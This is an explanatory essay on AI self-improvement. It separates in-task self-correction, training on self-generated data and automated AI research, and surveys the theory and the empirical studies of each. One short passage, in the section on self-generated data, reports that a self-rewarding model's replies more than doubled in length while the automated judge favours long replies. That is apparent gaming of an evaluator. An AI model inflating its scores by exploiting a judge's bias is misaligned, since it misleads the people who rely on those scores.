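# Self-correction, self-training and automated AI research: how to tell which of them compounds

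## Three processes called self-improvement

Researchers, companies and journalists use the phrase "AI self-improvement" for three different processes. In self-correction, a model revises its own answer during a task. In training on self-generated data, a developer trains a model on outputs that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. In automated AI research, AI systems propose ideas, write code, run experiments and analyse the results to develop better AI systems. All three already happen to some degree and can make AI better. But only automated research could, even in principle, make progress accelerate by itself, and only if each gain in AI raises research output faster than new ideas become harder to find.

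Most of the systems in question are large language models. Such a model is a mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its behaviour. Training sets the weights. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), developers usually train the model to predict text from a huge body of human writing, adjust it in several further stages, and then freeze the weights. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, which does not change the weights.

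Reinforcement learning is a common method in the later stages of training. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The verifier can be anything that judges an output right or wrong, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a person or another model. Training, inference and the experiments researchers run to test ideas all use computing power, which the field calls compute.

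A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses SWE-bench as an example. Each SWE-bench task consists of an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Models mostly do such work as agents. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, memory and tools that let the model act in steps, such as running a program, reading the error, editing a file and trying again.

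### One coding mistake, followed through each process

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that counts the days in a free trial running from 1 March to 7 March, both days included. The model writes a function that subtracts the start date from the end date, which returns six instead of the correct answer, seven.

In self-correction, a model fixes a mistake in its own answer. For example, it might write a function that returns a count one too low, then correct the code after the user points out that the count looks short or after rereading the code itself. This improves the answer but doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is just as likely to make the same mistake when another user asks for a similar function.

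Now suppose the developer confirms that the corrected function passes a test suite, adds it to many thousands of other checked solutions and trains the model on them. Training changes the weights, so the model counts inclusive dates correctly more often for every user, and it probably makes fewer similar mistakes elsewhere. The developer can repeat the process, with the improved model writing the next batch of solutions. But each round uses the same tests to decide what counts as correct and the same training method to turn the checked solutions into new weights.

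In the last version, an AI agent works as a researcher. It examines failed programs from several models and finds that a large share of the failures involve boundary cases, such as first days, last items and empty lists. It suspects the training method is the cause, because scoring a program as a whole gives little information about which line was wrong. It devises a method that scores boundary cases separately, tries it on small models, and finds that the errors fall. The company adopts the method, and every later model trained that way makes fewer such mistakes, including models that never saw the date function or anything like it. If one of those models takes over the research, it writes experiment code with fewer bugs.

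### Three tests

Three questions distinguish these cases. What changes? Does the change last after the task ends? Does the improved thing make the next improvement and, if so, does it do that better than before?

| Process | What changes | Outlasts the task? | Does the improved thing make the next improvement, and do it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | One answer | No, unless someone stores it | No. The next answer comes from the same unchanged model |
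| Training on self-generated data | The weights of a model | Yes | Partly. A better model writes the next batch of data, but the verifier and the training method stay as they were |
| Automated AI research | The methods that produce models | Yes, in every later model that uses them | Possibly. A better model can do the next round of research, and how much better it does it is an empirical matter |

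Most of the difficulty is in the last column, whose requirement is an old one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished ordinary self-improving software, which was already common, from recursive self-improvement, in which a system "gets better at getting better". His illustration is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If it is run on its own code, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The improved program does make the next improvement, but each gain is smaller because a faster optimiser that uses the same techniques finds the same things to fix.

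Yampolskiy also excludes gains that a system gets by acquiring more of what it already has. A program with twice the memory may run better, but it has not become better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. This distinction matters for any claim about AI progress, because companies have been buying far more chips while their models have been helping with research.

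A process can use its past output to raise its rate of output without compounding. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, which he spends. He has used past earnings to raise his earning rate, and he mistakes this for compound interest. But his total earnings now rise by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, which is still linear growth. If he had started with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest, his holding would have grown exponentially, by about 4 per cent a year.

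The same essay contains a test that also applies to AI research, which is to change the thing that supposedly feeds back and see whether the rate of progress changes. One of Yudkowsky's opponents had argued that chip progress was already recursive because engineers use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky replied by imagining that Intel's engineers of 2008 received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the next generation of chips, normally eighteen months away, might arrive in seventeen. One commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on decade-old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines would do. Neither of them had Intel's data, but the exchange shows why heavy use of a tool is weak evidence of strong feedback. Every engineer at Intel used a computer all day, and that alone does not show how much a better computer would have sped up their work.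 The same caution applies to figures for the share of a company's code that AI writes.

Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers running as software on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The doubling times sum to thirty-six months, so speed would double infinitely many times within that period. He said explicitly that this would not happen, in part because of physical limits. But the example shows a third kind of growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. The man with one bond gets linear growth, and the man who reinvests gets exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

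### From Good's argument to the present dispute

The idea is much older than language models. The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

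Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it could design better machines, but an intelligence explosion does not follow from this alone, because the definition does not specify how much better they would be. If the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the successor improves on itself by a further 5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before, then every machine designs a better one, as Good requires. Yet no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

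The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes both Good and Chalmers and reframes the question as one about returns on reinvestment. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, as his model. Whether its chain reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below one. In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. By analogy, AI systems that put their intelligence into improving AI might see their progress die out, grow at a steady exponential rate as the world economy does, or explode. Yudkowsky argued for the last of these possibilities,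 though he cautioned that the reactor proves nothing about minds.

The meaning of "recursive" was already in dispute by then. In the comments under the 2008 essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that it could mean either of two things. If it means accelerating growth, one has to show that any particular arrangement, such as fast researchers studying how to become faster, is recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, one has to show that the loop leads to acceleration, and Hanson noted that some such loops do not. Yudkowsky accepted neither reading, but conceded that a process that feeds back into itself can stall when its returns are too low.

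Much of the argument in 2026 repeats this exchange with more at stake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published in May, used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps speed up AI research. By that definition, recursive self-improvement had plainly begun. In the same article, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described a much higher bar, a system that could do the whole job without help when someone told it to "Make a better version of yourself". Clark put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

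A month later, the essay Clark wrote with Favaro used the term in its stricter sense. Anthropic reserves it for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says no such system exists yet. OpenAI announced that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, according to The Batch's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). The two companies may agree on the facts and differ only in how they use the term. Press reports have widened the term further. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes the prospect as models "teaching themselves", which fits training on self-generated data at least as well as it fits research.

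Genewein and colleagues deliberately define self-improvement more broadly, as any process in which AI helps AI research and development and the resulting systems help more. They sort the mechanisms by analogy with human evolution. Genetic improvement changes code and designs, including architectures, training algorithms and chips. Memetic improvement works through data that saves effort later, from proofs and software tools to a model's own written reasoning. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess and Go by learning from games against itself, is an example of memetic improvement because its design stayed fixed while its play improved. Cooperative improvement comes from groups of agents that specialise and use the resources this frees up to specialise further.

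The typology is useful as a list of places to look for feedback. Genetic improvement corresponds fairly well to automated research, and training on self-generated data counts as memetic. Self-correction would qualify only if someone keeps and reuses the corrected output. The cooperative kind has no counterpart among the three processes, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that much of it exists yet, because today's groups of agents mostly gain by working in parallel and specialise only superficially. They do think weak loops of some kind are "arguably already at play". But the definition is so broad that a model's stored notes and a fully automated laboratory both count as recursive self-improvement, so the label no longer distinguishes a loop that fades out from one that accelerates.

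Writers have also struggled to say what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the companies' claims, raises the question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Yampolskiy had noted the problem earlier: if each generation replaces most of the code, little of the original system remains to have improved itself. Genewein and colleagues answer that the word is purely structural and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. That seems right. A process of development persists from one round to the next, and at present it includes a company, its staff and its data centres as well as a model.

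### Automation, speed-up and acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) sets the term aside because of this confusion. It notes that some definitions would cover almost any technology in history, since most technologies have contributed to their own improvement at some point, while Anthropic's covers only full automation. The paper instead defines several narrower ideas. Research is automatable when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems can by themselves accelerate progress in AI capabilities, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

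The definitions separate three claims that people often confuse. Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency every twelve months, so that each year it needs half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. Its engineers then get AI tools that make all of their research go twice as fast, and the doubling time falls to six months. If it stays at six months, the company has had a one-off speed-up. The difference will be enormous over a few years, but nothing is pushing the pace up further. Progress would be accelerating if the doubling time kept falling, from six months to four and then to three, because each better model made research faster again. That acceleration would be self-sustaining only if it happened with staff and chips held constant, since a company that triples its computing power every year may well see its progress accelerate without a feedback loop.

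Research is automated when AI systems do the work, whether or not it speeds up. If a company handed all of its research to AI systems exactly as productive as the people they replaced, the research would at first continue at the same pace. If the difficulty of finding ideas then grew faster than the systems' ability to find them, progress would slow despite full automation. Good overlooks this case when he writes "unquestionably", and Cunningham and colleagues single out his sentence as an example of treating automation as sufficient for acceleration. Their own condition for acceleration depends on the combined strength of the feedback and does not require full automation. Research could also be automatable and still employ people for years, because organisations adopt tools slowly or because regulators insist on it.

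Anthropic's essay shows how easily the claims are confused. It describes a future in which AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, and it distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement. That distinction is about automation. But the essay also argues that "compounding acceleration" follows even if Anthropic's models never acquire good research judgement, because each researcher now steers far more work than before. That is a speed-up. It would compound only if the resulting better models let each researcher steer even more work, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research, and the essay estimates neither that gain nor the growth in difficulty.

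## Revising answers while the weights stay fixed

The simplest way for a model to correct itself is to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model for all three steps and repeats them in a loop. The model writes a draft, then gives feedback that names a specific flaw and a concrete change, then uses the feedback to write a new version. The loop runs up to four times, or stops earlier if the feedback indicates that nothing needs changing. Each rewriting prompt also includes the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, suggests the formula N(N+1)/2 in its feedback, and rewrites the program to use it.

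The loop worked well where quality is a matter of degree. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones 74.6 per cent of the time, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent. But its accuracy on school mathematics only rose from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the criticism step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the maths answers was that everything looked good. Gains also shrank from round to round. When models had to write a sentence containing up to thirty given concepts, their average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds.

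*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added an evaluator and a memory. An actor model attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a short note on what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt includes up to three of these notes. In a text-based household simulation, agents with this memory completed 130 of 134 tasks, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, across 12 trials. Agents without it stopped improving after six or seven trials. Reflexion also scored 91 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

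The evaluator's source of information varied by experiment. For programs, the model wrote its own tests and ran them. For a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether they matched. This turned out to matter a great deal, because an agent that retries only after learning that it was wrong can never replace a right answer with a wrong one.

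### Feedback from outside the model

Researchers call revision intrinsic when the model receives no new information after its first answer. In the free-trial example, a model that rereads its own function is revising intrinsically, but a user who remarks that the count looks short has supplied outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reported success depended on outside feedback. They took benchmarks on which earlier papers had found large gains and, like those papers, had the model answer, review its answer and answer again. In one condition, they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself whether to keep it.

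On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent with the stopping signal and fell to 38.1 per cent after one round without it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent with the signal and fell to 91.5 and then 89.0 per cent over two rounds without it. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy without the signal, and no other wording of the review prompt produced a gain.

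Some of the improvement with the signal requires no insight. On a multiple-choice question, a model that learns its first answer is wrong can guess among the remaining options and will sometimes be right. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses without the signal to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. Wrong options in CommonSenseQA also often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them.

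Flawed comparisons also inflated some early results. In the sentence-writing task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, first answers scored 81.8 per cent and revision lowered the score to 75.1. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a related problem in small and mid-sized models. If the scoring program cannot find the answer in a badly formatted first response but can find it in the second, the revision counts as a correction even though the reasoning may be no better. Formatting accounted for nearly all of the swing between apparent gains and losses.

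### A ceiling on repeated revision

Whether revision helps depends on two rates. Let c be the share of wrong answers that a round fixes, and w the share of right answers that it spoils. If accuracy before the round is a, accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stay right, and the second is the share that were wrong and become right. Accuracy stops changing when a round makes as many right answers wrong as it makes wrong answers right, so aw = (1 − a)c. Solving for a gives a = c/(c + w).

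Suppose each round of revision corrects 10 per cent of the wrong answers (c = 0.10) and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones (w = 0.05). Accuracy then tends to 0.10/0.15, or about 67 per cent, wherever it starts. A model that starts at 50 per cent rises to 52.5 per cent after one round and keeps improving towards that limit. A model that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78 per cent after one round (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10), then to about 76 per cent, and keeps falling towards the same limit.

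A round of revision therefore raises accuracy only if the model starts below the limit. As models improve, it becomes harder to raise accuracy through revision, because a strong model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. At 95 per cent accuracy, a model that fixes a tenth of its errors still becomes less accurate if it spoils more than one in 190 of its right answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the predictions stayed close to measured accuracy over five rounds. When they raised or lowered the starting accuracy, accuracy still ended at the same level. When they supplied a perfect verifier, which makes w zero, accuracy climbed towards 100 per cent.

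The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that each revision depends only on the latest answer. It also averages over questions that may differ greatly. On a question the model can never answer correctly, c is zero and further rounds don't help.

### Training models to revise

Prompting alone had a poor record by 2024, so researchers tried training models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to imitate its own successful corrections, but revising still made its answers worse. On a set of difficult maths problems, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent before this training and from 55.4 to 41.2 per cent after it. Adding examples in which a correct answer was left unchanged stopped the losses, but mainly because the model then made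 very few changes to its answers.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model has to learn to revise rather than just answer better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus when a wrong answer becomes right and a heavy penalty when a right answer becomes wrong. The trained model scored 60.0 per cent on first attempts and 64.4 per cent after revision. Most of its advantage over the original came from better first attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8 per cent, so learning to revise added less than three points over this simpler training.

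Results since then vary greatly from task to task. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that revision removed about two-thirds of the errors five recent models made on SAT problems, which require setting each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, revision added one to seven points.

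The published counts are enough to calculate c, w and the implied ceiling for individual cases. The ceilings below assume that later rounds would go like the first, which these three papers did not test.

| Model and task | Source | Right at first | Errors fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (w) | Right after one round | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | Kumar and colleagues | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% | 24% |
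| The same model after SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 34.6% | 49.7% | 6.1% | 65.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Stav and colleagues | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 35.4% | 37% |

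The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones but still lost accuracy, because it started above the accuracy at which corrections and new errors balance. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one point on Humanity's Last Exam, although a fifth of its answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

Reasoning models can revise their work before they give an answer. Developers train them to first write a long chain of reasoning, in which they may stop, question a step and try another route. Experimenters can prompt more revision by adding the word "Wait" to the reasoning, as *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did after planting errors in it.

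Most passages of this kind confirm what the model has already written, though they look like self-correction. *First Try Matters* (2025) tracked the successive candidate answers of eight models and found that the share of reflections that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2 per cent. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that spontaneous changes of approach were rare and usually went with lower accuracy, whereas changes triggered by the experimenters raised accuracy. The link between spontaneous changes and lower accuracy is weak evidence that changing course does harm, since a model may change course more often on problems it was going to get wrong anyway.

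Some newer models do better. On the picture puzzles in *AhaPro* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its accuracy from 4.5 to 15.9 per cent by revising its answers, and it never changed a right answer to a wrong one. But if each of the 400 puzzles counts once, at most 18 of its first answers were right. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 4.0 per cent of its wrong answers but changed 4.1 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose only from 42.2 to 42.8 per cent.

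Noticing the error seems to be the main difficulty, according to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), which examined 15,200 solutions by four open-weight models. Inserted expressions of doubt steered the models away from wrong paths, but the models solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even when the experimenters located the error. Where the instruction to reconsider appears also matters. In an example from *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), a model repeated its mistake when the instruction appeared inside its own reasoning, but corrected it when the same instruction came in a new user message.

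### When checking is easier than solving

A model can improve its answers without outside help only if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects it to psychology's distinction between recall and recognition. Someone who cannot recall a name, for example, may still pick it out of a list. The gap also resembles P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

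Finding a solution to a SAT problem may require a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. This probably explains why, in the experiments by Stav and colleagues, at most 2.1 per cent of all SAT answers went from right to wrong, compared with up to 13 per cent on other benchmarks. Across the parts of a general reasoning benchmark, the gain from revision also correlated with how easy the answers were to check (a correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated the ease of checking.

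Factual questions suit self-correction less well, because a model that never learned a date has little to check its answer against. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found no gap on a set of factual questions, and another in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

### Sampling many answers

Instead of having a model revise its answer, developers can ask it the same question many times and choose among the answers. If each try has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, ten tries will all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so at least one answer will be right about 65 per cent of the time. This helps only if the developers have a way to identify a correct answer.

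Majority voting works when the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 10 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per maths problem and found many problems on which correct solutions appeared, but too rarely to win a vote.

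The alternative is to use a verifier. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and 100 of 1,000 tries are right. It will accept 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in three is correct, however many tries the developer makes. If the developer stops at the first accepted answer, ten tries give a correct result about 32 per cent of the time, and unlimited tries give 33 per cent. If the verifier still accepted 90 per cent of right answers but never accepted a wrong one, ten tries would give 61 per cent. Adding a second check with the original error rates would raise the correct share of accepted answers from 33 to 69 per cent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Rerunning the same tests on the same program would not help, because it would give the same result.

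*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false acceptances cap accuracy in this way no matter how much compute is used. On two coding benchmarks whose tests missed some bugs, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed. So no amount of sampling could bring a weak model up to the accuracy of a single try by a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers counted against the score, the best number of tries was often below ten. A fixed verifier also becomes less useful as the model it checks improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o to check the answers of many models and found the largest gains for weak and middling ones.

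### What extra compute buys

More compute at inference can still make a large difference on suitable tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens per attempt to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though on only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets than older ones did, and solved harder tasks.

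The same experiments let the model submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. Even the smaller gain is a generous estimate, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

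Sampling more answers improves accuracy even without revision, so a fair test compares revision with independent sampling at equal compute. Huang and colleagues did this for debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 76.7 to 83.2 per cent, but it used six responses, and a majority vote over six independent responses scored 85.3. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0 and voting 88.2. Kumar and colleagues tested a model trained to revise its answers, and there revision beat voting. With 32 samples per problem, voting over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while using half of the samples to revise the other half gained 10.5.

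For reasoning models without such training, the evidence conflicts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts beat successive ones on competition maths for three models. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite at matched compute, using a vote weighted by the model's confidence. The voting rule may explain part of the disagreement. Compute can also differ when the number of answers is the same, because each revision has to process earlier attempts again.

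*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much repeated independent attempts should help on tasks with a continuous score, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program faster. Among eleven independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats one further attempt ten times out of eleven. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings in chess, ten-to-one odds correspond to a 400-point lead. The best of a hundred has the same lead over the best of ten, so each further 400 points takes ten times as much compute as the last.

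Liu and colleagues then ran four coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, for up to 100 million tokens per task. Several agents beat this rate at first, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than independent sampling would. On one packing problem, an agent that split 100 million tokens between three separate sessions scored 264 points higher than one that used a single long session. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to one approach early in a session and then mostly refines it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents whose task was to train other models. On harder tasks, these agents used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy.

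Leading human contestants in programming contests of ten to fourteen days, by contrast, gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before. The comparison somewhat favors people, because contestants who finish near the top are likely to have improved late. Liu and colleagues also aligned people and agents by clock time in only one contest. Still, gains would grow this way if contestants learned about the problem while working on it, but not if they only made repeated independent attempts.

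The model stays the same even when the agents succeed. If a system needs a hundred attempts to solve a hard problem, the solution may be valuable, but the next problem of the same difficulty will again take about a hundred attempts. In the earlier example, ten tries raise the chance of getting at least one right answer from 10 to 65 per cent, but the system has to make ten tries on every question. The gain carries over to other tasks only if someone stores it in the notes and tools around the model, or in the weights by training on the improved answers.

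## Training a model on data it generated

To train a model on its own best answers, developers have it answer a set of problems, use a filter to discard the bad answers, and train it on the rest. They then repeat these steps with the trained model, which should produce more good answers, including some to problems it could not solve before.

Most of the benefit of training a model on its own answers comes from filtering out the wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 per cent of the time. If it trains on all of its answers, four examples in five are wrong, and it learns to do what it already does. A perfect filter would leave only right answers. Even a filter that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones would raise the share of right answers from 20 to 53 per cent.

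*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this cycle to written reasoning. The model, GPT-J, reasoned its way to an answer on questions that people had already answered. If its answer was right, Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning. If not, they gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there, because a problem the model never solved would otherwise add nothing to the training data. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on everything they had kept and repeated the process. GPT-J reached 72.5 per cent on CommonSenseQA, compared with 60.0 per cent when trained to answer directly. But the filter checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is also kept.

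*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) filtered training data without using known answers. Llama 2 wrote several replies to each request, scored them itself, and was then trained to produce replies more like the high-scoring ones than the low-scoring ones. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Its scores also agreed slightly better with human rankings, so the filter improved along with the model. However, the replies more than doubled in length, and the automated judge that decided the wins tends to favour long replies.

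AlphaZero had a far better filter, since the rules of chess determine who won. It also used search before each move, exploring possible continuations and usually finding a better move than its neural network would pick alone. Training teaches the network to predict the move that the search chose, and the next search starts from that stronger network. In AlphaGo Zero, the program's direct predecessor, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. AlphaZero also always had a suitable opponent, because it played against itself. Even so, after a steep early rise, its chess rating had nearly levelled off by the end of training.

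### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards brings this approach to language models. The model writes its own reasoning, and the verifier is a program that checks only the result, such as a number, a proof or a piece of code. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, generating the data and training on it become a single loop, and nobody has to write out model reasoning for the system to imitate. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models all used this method, according to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

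A common version, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then scores 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, and training adjusts the weights to make the successes more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

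A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model learns nothing from problems that have become easy or from those still far too hard. People can write more, but experts need a long time to write problems hard enough for a strong model, and He and colleagues point out that reliable answers become hard to obtain once models match those experts. Several groups have responded by having models write the problems too.

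### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves problems about short Python programs. It writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, a suitable input or the output from the other two. The reward for proposing a problem is one minus the model's success rate on it, or zero if the model never solves it. A problem that the model solves one time in eight therefore gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight gets 0.125. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged.

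A 7-billion-weight coding model trained this way raised its average score across coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people selected. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though every training problem was about code. Larger models gained more. On tests similar to the training problems, a 3-billion-weight model levelled off, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights were still improving after 200 training steps.

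*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the Python check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers agree, which should indicate a question at the edge of the Solver's ability. The method beat Absolute Zero on maths tests, so early gains don't require an outside check. The comparison is uneven, though, because R-Zero trained on maths and Absolute Zero on code.

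Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the fourth round made the model worse. Smaller models peaked earlier. When Huang, Yu and colleagues compared the Solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's, agreement fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 in the second and 63 in the third. The questions were getting harder, so the majority answer was wrong more often, and the Solver trained on those wrong answers.

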